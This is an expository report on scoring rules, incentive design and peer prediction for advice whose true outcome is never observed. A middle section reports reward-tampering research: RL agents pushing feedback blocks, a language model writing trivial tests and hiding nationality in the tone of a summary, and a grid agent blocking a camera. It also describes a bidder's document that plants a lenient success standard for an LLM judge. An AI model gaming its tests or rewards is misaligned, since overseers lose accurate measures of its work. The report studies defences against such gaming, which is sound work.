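# Scoring Advice and Predictions When the True Outcome Cannot Be Observed

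## How does a scoring rule reward honesty, and what breaks when the outcome is never seen?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by comparing it with what happened. Weather services use scoring rules to rank forecasting methods, economists use them to pay people for stating their beliefs, and engineers use them to train models, calling them loss functions. Under a well-chosen rule, a forecaster maximizes their expected grade by reporting what they believe. But the rule can't grade a forecast without an outcome, and much valuable advice concerns things nobody will ever observe.

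The principal is the person or institution that asks for reports, acts on them and pays for them. The adviser is anyone, human or model, whose report the principal scores. Before reporting, the adviser receives a signal, which is private information that bears on the question. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) uses this setup, with the example of a client that wants to migrate a production system and must choose among competing providers. In a simpler version, a company is considering hiring a contractor to move its software to new servers. The adviser's signal is what it saw of this contractor's earlier work, and it reports a probability that the migration will finish on time.

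### Paying for a probability

Suppose the company pays the adviser in proportion to the probability it put on what actually happened. A report of 0.7 earns 0.7 if the contractor finishes on time and 0.3 if not. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.7 can then expect to earn more by exaggerating. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected payment of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting complete certainty that the contractor will finish on time gives 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the linear score and show that it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the outcome they think most likely.

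In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a U.S. Weather Bureau paper, Brier (1950) complained that grading schemes led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the grade than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a grade that gave forecasters no reason to do this.

Suppose an adviser believes that the migration will finish on time with probability p, and reports probability q. The outcome y is 1 if the migration finishes on time and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S(q, y) is proper if, for every p, reporting q = p maximizes the adviser's expected score, calculated using p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same for every report and so gives the adviser no reason to be honest.

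Brier's rule, for a yes-or-no event, is

S(q, y) = −(q − y)²

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the literature uses both sign conventions, and that most recent work omits the minus sign and treats the score as a penalty. In this report, a higher score is always better.

Take the adviser who believes 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it expects −(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21. If it plays safe and reports 0.5, it expects −0.25. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, it expects −(0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²), which is also −0.25. Both misreports are 0.2 away from the belief, and both cost 0.04, which is 0.2 squared. This holds for every belief and every report, because the expected penalty splits into two parts:

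p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The adviser cannot change p(1 − p), the uncertainty left in the event given what it knows. The report q affects only (q − p)², the squared distance between the report and the belief p, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

Brier's own example shows the same thing. The original formula adds the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as those above, and lower is better. In Brier's table of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, twice the 0.21 above, and one who gave 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

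A graph also shows why any proper score rewards honesty. For the Brier score, plotting an honest adviser's expected score against its belief p gives the bowl-shaped curve G(p) = p² − p. Choosing a report q amounts to choosing the line tangent to the curve at q, and the adviser's expected score is that line's height at its true belief p. Because the curve bends upward, the line lies below it everywhere except at q. The gap at p is the penalty for misreporting, which is (p − q)² for the Brier score. McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971) found that proper scores correspond to convex curves when an event has finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper, which became the standard journal reference, extended the result to forecasts of practically anything.

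### The logarithmic score and the price of silence

The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened:

S(q, y) = ln q if y = 1, and ln(1 − q) if y = 0

It too is strictly proper. The table gives the expected scores for an adviser who believes 0.7.

| Report | Linear score (improper) | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
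| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Both proper scores rank the honest report highest, but they rank other reports differently. If an adviser's belief is 0.7, the Brier score penalizes reports of 0.5 and 0.9 equally, while the logarithmic score penalizes 0.9 nearly twice as much as 0.5. The logarithmic penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is asymmetric. Reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.154, while reporting 0.7 with a belief of 0.9 gives 0.116. Savage showed that for a yes-or-no event, a penalty that is the same in both directions must depend on the squared distance, as Brier's does. The choice of rule matters because advisers are always imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper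 scores can rank the same flawed forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

Improper scores are still in use. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) showed in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* that "error distance", a popular way to grade guesses about where in a network an epidemic began, is improper.

What makes the logarithmic score special for this subject is its link to information. The entropy of an uncertain quantity Y, written H(Y), is the average of −ln of the probability of whatever happens. It is largest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. The mutual information between Y and a signal X is the amount by which the signal reduces that uncertainty, on average:

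I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

In the migration example, suppose the chance of finishing on time is 0.5 without any private knowledge. The adviser's signal is good or bad with equal probability, and the chance is 0.7 after a good signal and 0.3 after a bad one. An adviser who reports the probability the signal implies expects a log score of −0.611 in either case. One who withholds the signal and reports 0.5 expects −0.693, which is 0.082 lower. The entropy of the outcome is 0.693 before the signal and 0.611 after it, so the mutual information between the signal and the outcome is also 0.082.

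In general, the gain from adding a signal X to the information Z that a forecast of Y already uses is exactly the mutual information between X and Y given Z. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) proves this in a few lines. The gain is the average logarithm of Pr(Y | Z, X) / Pr(Y | Z). Multiplying the top and bottom by Pr(X | Z) gives a ratio that compares how often X and Y occur together, given Z, with how often they would if they were unrelated given Z. The average logarithm of that ratio is the definition of the mutual information between X and Y given Z.

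In Della Penna's version of the result, an adviser that passes on only part of its signal has an expected loss equal to the extra information the full signal holds about the outcome. If the adviser knows two facts about the contractor, leaving out the second loses nothing when it adds nothing to the first, but loses a lot when it is the one that matters. Other proper scores also penalize withholding information, in different units. Under the Brier score, the expected loss from the same omission is 0.04, the average squared distance by which the signal moves the belief.

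The principal can choose how much money each point of the score is worth, because multiplying a proper score by a positive constant leaves it proper. If a company pays $10,000 times the logarithmic score, plus a fixed fee to keep the total positive, this signal is worth about $820 to the adviser. An adviser that has to spend $2,000 of its time to obtain the signal will not do so. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) derives the same identity and reports that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists, so anyone who measures information from a limited number of reports will get a somewhat biased answer.

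### What the guarantee assumes

All of this rests on three assumptions that are easy to overlook in the algebra.

The simplest requirement is that someone observes the outcome y in time to base the payment on it, because the score can't be computed without y.

The calculation also holds p fixed while the adviser varies q, which is valid only if the report does not affect the outcome. A published forecast of a bank run can help start one, so the adviser's choice of report also influences p. Della Penna calls the required condition action-neutrality, meaning that the probabilities of what the principal scores against must not depend on the adviser's report.

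Finally, the adviser must care only about the score. Della Penna lists some who do not: a vendor who wants to win the contract, an employee who prefers one project, and a forecaster with an ideological stake in the decision. A small outside interest can be enough to make them misreport. Suppose the company has already hired the contractor and will promise them a second job if the adviser reports 0.8 or higher. The adviser believes 0.7. Under a Brier score multiplied by $10,000, reporting 0.8 costs the adviser an expected $100. If the contractor pays the adviser a $200 referral fee for the second job, the adviser does better by reporting 0.8. Because the penalty is squared, halving the size of the lie cuts the expected loss to a quarter. A principal can increase the payments tied to the score, but needs some idea of how large the outside interest is.

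The adviser must also value the score in proportion to its size, and people who dislike risk do not value money that way. Suppose an adviser is paid 1 − (q − y)² for reporting q when the outcome is y, and its satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. If it believes the probability is 0.7, its best report is about 0.65, because a report closer to 0.5 reduces the difference between the two possible payments. This modest bias comes from risk aversion rather than dishonest motives.

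### Four reasons an outcome goes missing

When nobody sees the outcome, it helps to ask why. The answer determines whether money or patience could bring it back.

The outcome may be counterfactual. Suppose the company hires contractor A and turns away contractor B, whom the adviser had given a 0.8 chance of finishing on time. No one can now find out whether B would have done so, however much they spend. This case is awkward because the advice itself often creates the gap. Here, B's result is missing because the company listened to the adviser.

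The outcome may be too far in the future. For example, a coastal city might ask a forecaster in 2026 for the probability that the sea will rise by more than a metre by 2100. The answer will be easy to read off a tide gauge in 2100, but the city has to decide about its sea wall now, and the forecaster wants to be paid now. Promising to pay according to the outcome in 2100 adds little incentive to be honest. At a 5% discount rate, a misreport that costs the forecaster $400 in 2100 costs about $11 in today's money, even if the forecaster expects to be around to pay it.

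The outcome may be too costly to check. The adviser predicts that the migrated system will have no serious security holes, and only a full audit, at several times the price of the advice, could show whether that is true. Money does help in this case, and the principal need not audit everything. If it checks one prediction in twenty, chosen at random and without regard to what the adviser reported, honesty is still the adviser's best strategy. The expected penalty for lying falls to a twentieth, but the principal can restore it by multiplying the score by twenty. This is the mildest of the four cases, as long as the principal can afford some checks.

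The question may also be a matter of judgement, such as whether an essay is good or a paper deserves publication, which no later event can settle. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) deals with such questions in product and vendor ratings and academic reviewing. One can define the right answer as the verdict of an ideal panel, but someone has to choose the panel, and that choice is a decision rather than an observation.

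Real questions often mix these. "Would B have done a better job?" is counterfactual and partly a matter of taste.

A company that can't observe the outcome can score its adviser against a substitute, such as a customer survey or a second opinion. The result about information implies that the logarithmic score then rewards information about whatever is used as y. If the company uses a satisfaction survey taken a month after the migration, the adviser earns money for knowing how the survey will turn out. It earns nothing for also knowing about a security hole that no respondent will notice, however valuable that knowledge is to the company.

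Systematic work on such substitutes expanded in 2004 and 2005. Miller and colleagues kept the proper scoring rule and changed only its target. Their method turns each rater's report into a forecast of another rater's report and scores that forecast. Their paper, published in a journal in 2005, gave the field its usual name, peer prediction. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, a 2024 survey by Frongillo and Waggoner, also uses the more literal name, information elicitation without verification. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a different method published in 2004, asked people to give their own answers and predict how others would answer.

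## What has to be specified in place of the outcome?

The thing the principal compares a report with is usually called the label. It may be the true outcome or a substitute, such as the customer survey.

An observed outcome settles several matters automatically. If the question is whether the migration finished by 1 June, everybody knows what the forecast was about, and the answer can be checked against the calendar, which the adviser can't alter. With a substitute, these matters have to be decided explicitly. Della Penna reduces the decisions to three questions: what does the principal score, how does it produce the label, and by which causal paths may an adviser affect its own label?

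### What to score, and against what

A report often contains several things worth scoring, such as a probability, a recommendation and a plan. A proper scoring rule can score the probability directly. For a recommendation, Della Penna suggests rewarding the adviser with the value the label gives the recommended action, whether or not the principal takes it. Suppose the company has both contractors move one small database as a trial, and A earns 80 points and B earns 55. An adviser who recommended A gets 80, even if the company goes on to hire B. The adviser therefore does best by recommending whichever contractor it expects to score higher in the trial. But it has no reason to reveal how confident it is, because an adviser who is 51% sure of A and one who is 99% sure make the same recommendation.

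The question has to match the label used to score the answer. Suppose the adviser thinks the migration has a 0.7 chance of succeeding, but knows that the company's tests are lenient and puts the chance of a pass at 0.85. Under any strictly proper score computed from the tests, the adviser expects to earn the most by reporting 0.85. If the company asks whether the migration will succeed, the adviser expects to earn less by truthfully answering 0.7. The company can ask about the tests instead, or try to make them a better measure of success.

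It also needs a rule for producing the label, and it should fix that rule before the reports arrive so that they can't influence it. Otherwise, an adviser who knows a lot about security but little about cost could fill a report with security warnings, prompt the company to order a security audit, and then earn money for predicting the audit. The table gives the main kinds of label on Della Penna's list, applied to the migration.

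| Kind of label | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct check | Hidden tests of the finished system | Exists only for the contractor who got the job |
| Proxy | A trial migration before the decision | The trial may not resemble the job |
| Another report | A second consultant's forecast | The two may collude or share a mistake |
| Judged evidence | A panel's verdict on the evidence submitted | Advisers may withhold evidence or sway the panel |
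| Mixture | Tests, an audit and a panel combined | May count the same information twice |

### What a report may affect

A report must be able to influence the decision, because advice that can't is useless. The danger is that it also influences the label that determines its author's pay. Suppose the coastal city scores its sea-level forecaster against the consensus of an expert panel in 2035. If the panel members read the forecaster's report before they vote, a confident report can pull the consensus towards its own forecast. The forecaster then earns money for being persuasive, regardless of how much it knows about sea levels.

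Della Penna keeps these paths apart by having the principal create three objects. One is the standardized report, which Della Penna calls "hardened advice". It is the official content of what an adviser submitted, without its presentation. Two reports that give the same facts in different words should produce the same standardized report, and so the same decision and payment. Standardizing a report can remove useful nuance, so this step needs testing like any other part of the scheme.

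The public decision record states what the principal chose and what it found along the way. It may draw on every adviser's standardized report.

The reference label is the label the principal intends to use for one particular adviser, and it has a restricted list of inputs. For adviser i, it is

Yᵢ° = f(Z, e₋ᵢ, Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Z is the decision record; e₋ᵢ is the set of standardized reports from everyone except adviser i; Xᵢ is outside data that the principal has authorized, such as test results; and Uᵢ is chance, such as a random draw of which tests to run. Adviser i's own report is not an input, so rewriting it does not change the label if these four inputs stay fixed. The payment still depends on the report because the scoring rule compares the report with the label.

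The label the company uses in practice may depart from this ideal. For example, an evaluator may see a badly redacted transcript or guess from other documents what the adviser wrote. Della Penna calls the size of this departure "leakage". The more leakage there is, the more an honest report must be worth to remain the adviser's best choice.

### One model call, or several separate steps

In Della Penna's version of the migration example, the contractors who bid are also the advisers. Each contractor submits a free-form document with a plan, forecasts, references, caveats, proposed milestones and claims about its skills. The company cares about completion time, reliability, security, cost and how easily it could reverse the change.

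The quick way to run this is to have a language model do everything in a single call: read the documents, pick a contractor, later decide whether the work succeeded, explain the result and set the payments. Suppose one contractor's document contains the sentence "A migration of this kind is successful if the main service is running on Monday morning." This is harmless as advice, but it is still in the model's context when the model judges the work, and the model may adopt it as the standard. The contractor could then get full marks for a migration that lost a week of backups. Readers of the final explanation would not easily notice, because the model wrote it with the same document in its context.

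Separating the steps changes what each part of the system can see:

1. A conversion step turns each document into a standardized report, listing claims, the passages that support them, assumptions, and probabilities for each milestone. Persuasive language stays visible to human readers but doesn't count as evidence.
2. The company chooses a contractor and a plan using all the standardized reports, including the winner's. It records its findings on reliability, budget and risk.
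3. For each contractor, the company builds a label from evidence outside that contractor's own report. This could be logs of the work, hidden tests, the client's acceptance, a later audit, or judgements based on the other reports.
4. A writer, human or model, explains the decision and the payments from the record and its supporting evidence. The explanation can't change either of them.

The monthly backup logs now count against the contractor, regardless of what it wrote in its document about Monday morning. The winner can still influence its label by doing better work, which improves its hidden-test results. The company welcomes this influence because it comes through the work and not the report.

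Giving the steps different names does not separate them if information still flows between them. A separate "evaluator" call is no safer when its input includes the contractor's document, a summary the contractor wrote, or a marking scheme the document could influence. Two calls to the same model can also share biases or retrieve the same files. Della Penna suggests access controls, secret tests and evaluation by a different model.

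### The label must still depend on the facts

The label has to be related to the adviser's signal, or it would be useless, and the relation should come from a common cause. In the migration example, the contractor's competence affects both the earlier work the adviser saw and the results of the hidden tests. The signal and the test results therefore tend to agree, although neither affects the other.

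Two thought experiments separate the good kind of connection from the bad kind. In the first, the adviser writes something different while the facts and the adviser's signal stay the same. This should not change the probabilities for the label. In the second, the contractor is worse, so the adviser probably receives a different signal, and the probabilities for the label should change.

Scoring an adviser against a label that fails the second test penalizes honest reports. For example, the company might score the earlier adviser, whose signal implies a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, against a coin flip. Nobody can tamper with the coin, but under the Brier score an honest report of 0.7 or 0.3 scores −0.29 on average, while ignoring the signal and reporting 0.5 scores −0.25.

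Nobody would use a coin on purpose, but a more elaborate scheme can amount to the same thing. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, describes a project in which a team of language-model agents tried to design payments for honest grading. In the underlying model, a student's performance in a course is

performance = ability − course difficulty + a random term

The random term covers how well this student happened to do this time. A grader sees the performance with some error. To stop graders from influencing the labels they were scored against, the agents used a leave-one-out label, which is built without the report being scored. They removed the grades for that student in that course, used the remaining grades to estimate the student's ability and the course's difficulty, and scored the grader against the resulting prediction.

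The flaw is that the prediction contains no information about the random term. Suppose a student's other results point to a 70, and the grader reads a paper that deserves an 85. The label will be about 70 however good the paper is, so a grader who reports 85 expects to miss by 15 points, while one who reports 70 without opening the paper expects to miss by none. In the test case that Koren reports, a constant report scored −1.130, and the supposedly honest report, a blend of the grader's observation and the prediction, scored −1.348. The project's reviewer step rejected the scheme. Koren warns that the draft's mathematics is unverified, but this flaw doesn't depend on any difficult step. If graders were unsure of a student's general ability, a good paper would be some evidence of it, and graders would be rewarded for reporting that evidence, but still not for noticing that this particular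 paper was good.

The scheme already assumed at least two graders for each piece of work. The other grader's mark on the same paper would have reflected the random term, and the first grader's report need not have influenced that mark. When the agents removed everything the first grader might have influenced, they also removed the only data that reflected the information the first grader had.

### When influence travels through the decision

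The list of permitted inputs leaves a gap. The reference label may depend on the decision record, which depends on the report, so an adviser with no access to the evaluator can still affect the label by changing what the principal does.

Suppose the adviser believes that contractor A has a 0.7 chance of finishing on time and contractor B has a 0.1 chance. The company will hire whichever contractor gets the higher reported probability, and it will apply the Brier score only to the forecast for the one it hires. An honest adviser gets A hired and expects a score of −0.21. If the adviser instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the company hires B, and the adviser expects −0.09 because B's failure is easier to predict. The adviser gains by talking the company into a bad choice, even though the label depends only on whether the hired contractor finishes on time and no evaluator sees the report.

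Ruling this out takes action-neutrality, the condition that scoring against an observed outcome already needed. The list of inputs guarantees only that, *given the decision*, the report doesn't affect the label. Action-neutrality drops the qualification:

P(Yᵢ° = y | s) is the same for every report adviser i could submit

where s stands for the signals that all the advisers received. When this holds, and the adviser has no outside interest in the decision, the usual argument for a strictly proper score works with the label in place of the outcome.

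Sea level meets the condition because the city's decision to build a wall does not affect the height of the sea in 2100. A forecaster can therefore influence the decision without influencing the sea level. Hiring decisions usually violate the condition, since only the chosen contractor produces a result. The company can restore it by scoring the adviser on a trial that both contractors finished before anyone read the report. It could also see how each contractor performs by having both migrate full copies of the system, at roughly twice the cost. Or it could choose a contractor before opening the report, though the advice would then come too late for this decision. Each remedy has a drawback, and the best choice depends on how much the principal needs the advice to determine what it does next.

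### How machine learning met the same problem

Machine learning researchers had already studied systems that influence their own grades. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. If an action increases the reward by changing the reward mechanism itself, ordinary training will favour that action.

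In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to break the link. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other, called the query. Training uses only that rating.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the supervisor instead rates a query chosen independently of the action, and the agent takes each action half the time. Tampering then adds 10 to half of all ratings, regardless of the query. Queries about working average 1 + 5 = 6 and queries about tampering average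 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent learns to work.

The general proof has the same structure. Write k for the query, δ(k) for the supervisor's true rating and c for the distortion. Training shifts the agent's behaviour in the direction ∇ log π(k), which makes k more likely, by an amount proportional to the rating received. Since c depends on the action taken, and the agent drew that action independently of k, the average shift is

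E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The final factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must always add up to one. Only the true ratings remain.

This depends on the distortion being the same for every query. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, queries about tampering would average 5 and queries about working would stay at 1, so the agent would learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate this assumption.

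They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so agents could tamper with it by pushing the blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples, while the two decoupled agents tampered in 6% and 12%. An agent whose training signal was out of reach also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so accidental contact could explain the better decoupled agent's rate. Decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement, because agents that considered just the current step and learned from a supervisor's ratings of the actions they actually took had lower tampering rates than the standard agent, at 18% and 26%. Using a trained detector to penalize tampering failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

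Two years later, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, put the idea in causal terms and treated decoupled approval as a special case. They first label part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. The agent then gets credit only for effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. To calculate this credit, the designer works out what state the delicate part would have been in under some default action, and computes the reward as if it were in that state.

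In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The modified agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short path.

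A reference label works in much the same way, since it scores the adviser according to what the label would be without any direct effect from the report. In the 2022 paper's simulation of content recommendation, users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and removing the incentive to change their tastes slowed the change but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations shifted tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the delicate part must also be stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Similarly, an adviser with no incentive to sway a panel may still sway it by writing clearly. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal what the delicate part would have been, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

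In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that the same tests would grade. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which raised its measured score, but its code did badly on better tests that it never saw. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The model is therefore no longer rewarded for writing tests that its code will easily pass, and its code did better on the unseen tests.

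The protection disappeared when approval depended on what actually happened next. In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, and a second step used the summary to accept or reject them. Nationality predicted the correct answer, so the model could gain by conveying it indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. Although the copy was not being trained, its decisions still let the summary influence its own approval. Basing approval only on an overseer's expectations removes that influence, though the model can still gain by making a single step look better than it is.

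How to build such an overseer remains unsettled. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a toy grid world in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the published results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier, the best run also showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

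## Can another person's report stand in for the truth?

A second opinion is often the easiest label for a principal to get. Suppose the company asks two advisers, Alice and Bob, whether a contractor is good or bad. Each answers from what they saw of the contractor's earlier work, without talking to the other. Everyone knows that 90% of contractors are good and that an adviser's impression is right 80% of the time. The company will never learn whether this contractor is good, so it can only compare the two answers.

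### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays each adviser $1 if their answers match. Suppose Alice saw poor work. Since most contractors are good, she may have seen a good one on a bad day. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this contractor is good falls from 0.9 to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

If Bob is honest, he will say "good" with probability 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.615, so Alice expects about 38 cents for saying "bad" and 62 cents for saying "good". If she saw good work, the probability that Bob says "good" is 0.784, so she also says "good". The company therefore hears "good" whatever she saw, and it loses the rare bad reports, which it needs most.

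Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, call schemes of this kind output agreement. The best-known example is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score when they type the same word. The game produced labels for over a hundred million images, so rewarding agreement can work. According to Waggoner and Chen, output agreement elicits common knowledge, meaning what all the players know, know that the others know, and so on. Two strangers looking at a photograph of a dunnock will both type "bird". A player who recognizes the species has no reason to name it, because the other player probably doesn't recognize it. Common knowledge is enough for labelling pictures, but a company hires an adviser for knowledge that other people lack.

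### Turning an answer into a prediction

Miller and colleagues keep the question and change the payment. When Alice says "bad", the company works out what an adviser who saw poor work would expect from Bob, and treats her answer as a forecast that he will say "good" with probability 0.615. When she says "good", it treats her answer as a forecast of 0.784. It then scores the forecast against Bob's answer with a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, Alice's payments are:

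| Alice's answer | Bob says "good" | Bob says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" (forecast 0.784) | −0.047 | −0.614 |
| "Bad" (forecast 0.615) | −0.148 | −0.379 |

If Alice saw poor work, her expected score is −0.237 for saying "bad" and −0.265 for saying "good". If she saw good work, it is −0.169 for saying "good" and −0.198 for saying "bad". In both cases, lying lowers her expected score by 0.028, the squared distance between the two forecasts. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself, as long as she trusts the company to do it.

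The table also shows why this works when paying for agreement doesn't. Switching her report from "good" to "bad" gains Alice about 0.24 if Bob says "bad" and loses her about 0.10 if he says "good", so switching is worthwhile if she thinks there is at least a 30% chance that he will say "bad". She puts that chance at 38% after seeing poor work and 22% after seeing good work, so in both cases she expects to earn more by reporting what she saw.

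This assumes that Bob is honest. The same calculation applies to him if Alice is honest, so neither can gain by being the only one to lie. Honesty by both is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

The incentive to do the work is much weaker than the table might suggest. If Alice doesn't look at the contractor's earlier work, her best answer is "good". She then loses 0.028 points in the 26% of cases in which she would have seen poor work, so looking gains her only 0.0074 points on average. If looking takes $2 worth of her time, the company has to pay about $270 a point, and her payment can then vary by more than $150 depending on what Bob says. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough payment per point always exists. To protect raters who dislike risk, they suggest scoring each rater against several others and averaging,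 or paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize.

### What the company has to know

To calculate 0.615 and 0.784, the company must know how common good contractors are and how often advisers' impressions are right. Miller and colleagues propose estimating such figures from past ratings. The advisers must also believe the same figures, which is called the common prior assumption. Suppose Alice privately thinks that only half of all contractors are good. After seeing good work, she expects a 68% chance that Bob will say "good" and a 32% chance that he will say "bad". Because 32% is above the 30% threshold, she does best by saying "bad" about a contractor whose work impressed her. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters also report their prior beliefs, preferably before they see the product. In another approach, Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, people predict the others' answers.

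Alice must also have no other information about what Bob will say. If she knows that he dislikes contractors who use a certain programming language, she can improve her score by answering as he would. Miller and colleagues compare this to the "yes man" in a 1993 model by Canice Prendergast, an employee who reports what the boss is likely to think. Another problem arises if advisers report one after another and the company scores each against the next. The last adviser has nobody to be scored against and so no reason to take care. The adviser before is then scored against an unreliable report, and the same problem spreads back through the earlier advisers. The solution in the 2004 draft is to have the last few advisers report at the same time and score them against each other in a ring.

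Zhang and Chen (2014) show in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* that no peer-scoring rule can make an adviser strictly prefer to report two signals truthfully unless those signals lead it to different beliefs about what the others saw. The payment depends only on the reports, so if two signals imply the same thing about everyone else's reports, whatever answer pays best after one also pays best after the other. Peer scoring, like the customer survey, therefore gives Alice no reason to mention a security hole that doesn't change what she expects the others to report. Waggoner and Chen prove more broadly that no scheme can guarantee that honesty is strictly best without some assumption about the advisers' information or some knowledge of it on the principal's part.

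### Equilibria that reveal nothing

Honesty is an equilibrium of the 2005 method, but there are others. Suppose Bob always says "good". Then Alice earns −0.047 for "good" and −0.148 for "bad", so she says "good" too, and neither needs to look at any of the contractor's work. Both earn more than the −0.187 they would average if they were honest. This is an uninformative equilibrium, and Waggoner and Chen show that almost every scheme without verification has one. If Bob's answer doesn't depend on the contractor, Alice can't use what she saw to predict his answer, so she loses nothing by ignoring what she saw.

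Miller and colleagues point out that if raters fund each other's payments, so that the total is always zero, they can't all make more money by colluding. But if everyone averages zero either way, saying "good" without looking still saves effort.

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested which equilibrium people choose in an experiment with nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Players imagined themselves as children collecting sweets on Halloween from a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. Both types gave out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown paid each player according to how their claim compared with the others'. Groups of three or four played together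 for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims.

The researchers tried four payment tables, under all of which honesty was an equilibrium:

| Payment table | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on an uninformative pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
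| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Four players, identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

The last two tables made the obvious uninformative patterns unstable or unprofitable, and players mostly avoided them, but they didn't become honest. Under the third table, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do.

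In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round.

This result counts against peer scoring, though the test conditions were unfavorable to it. Telling the truth took no effort, since players already had the sweet in front of them, whereas the main reason to pay advisers is to get them to do work they would otherwise skip. Playing repeatedly with the same partners also made it easier to coordinate. The flat-fee players saw nobody else's claims, so they differed from the peer-scored players in more than how they were paid. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the first two points and suggest testing tasks that take more effort and reshuffling the groups every round.

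### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) found a way to make empty agreement worthless when advisers answer the same question about several similar things. It goes like this:

1. Alice and Bob both review contractor 1. Alice also reviews contractor 2, and Bob reviews contractor 3. Neither knows which contractor they share.
2. Each gains a point if their answers about contractor 1 match.
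3. Each loses a point if Alice's answer about contractor 2 matches Bob's answer about contractor 3.

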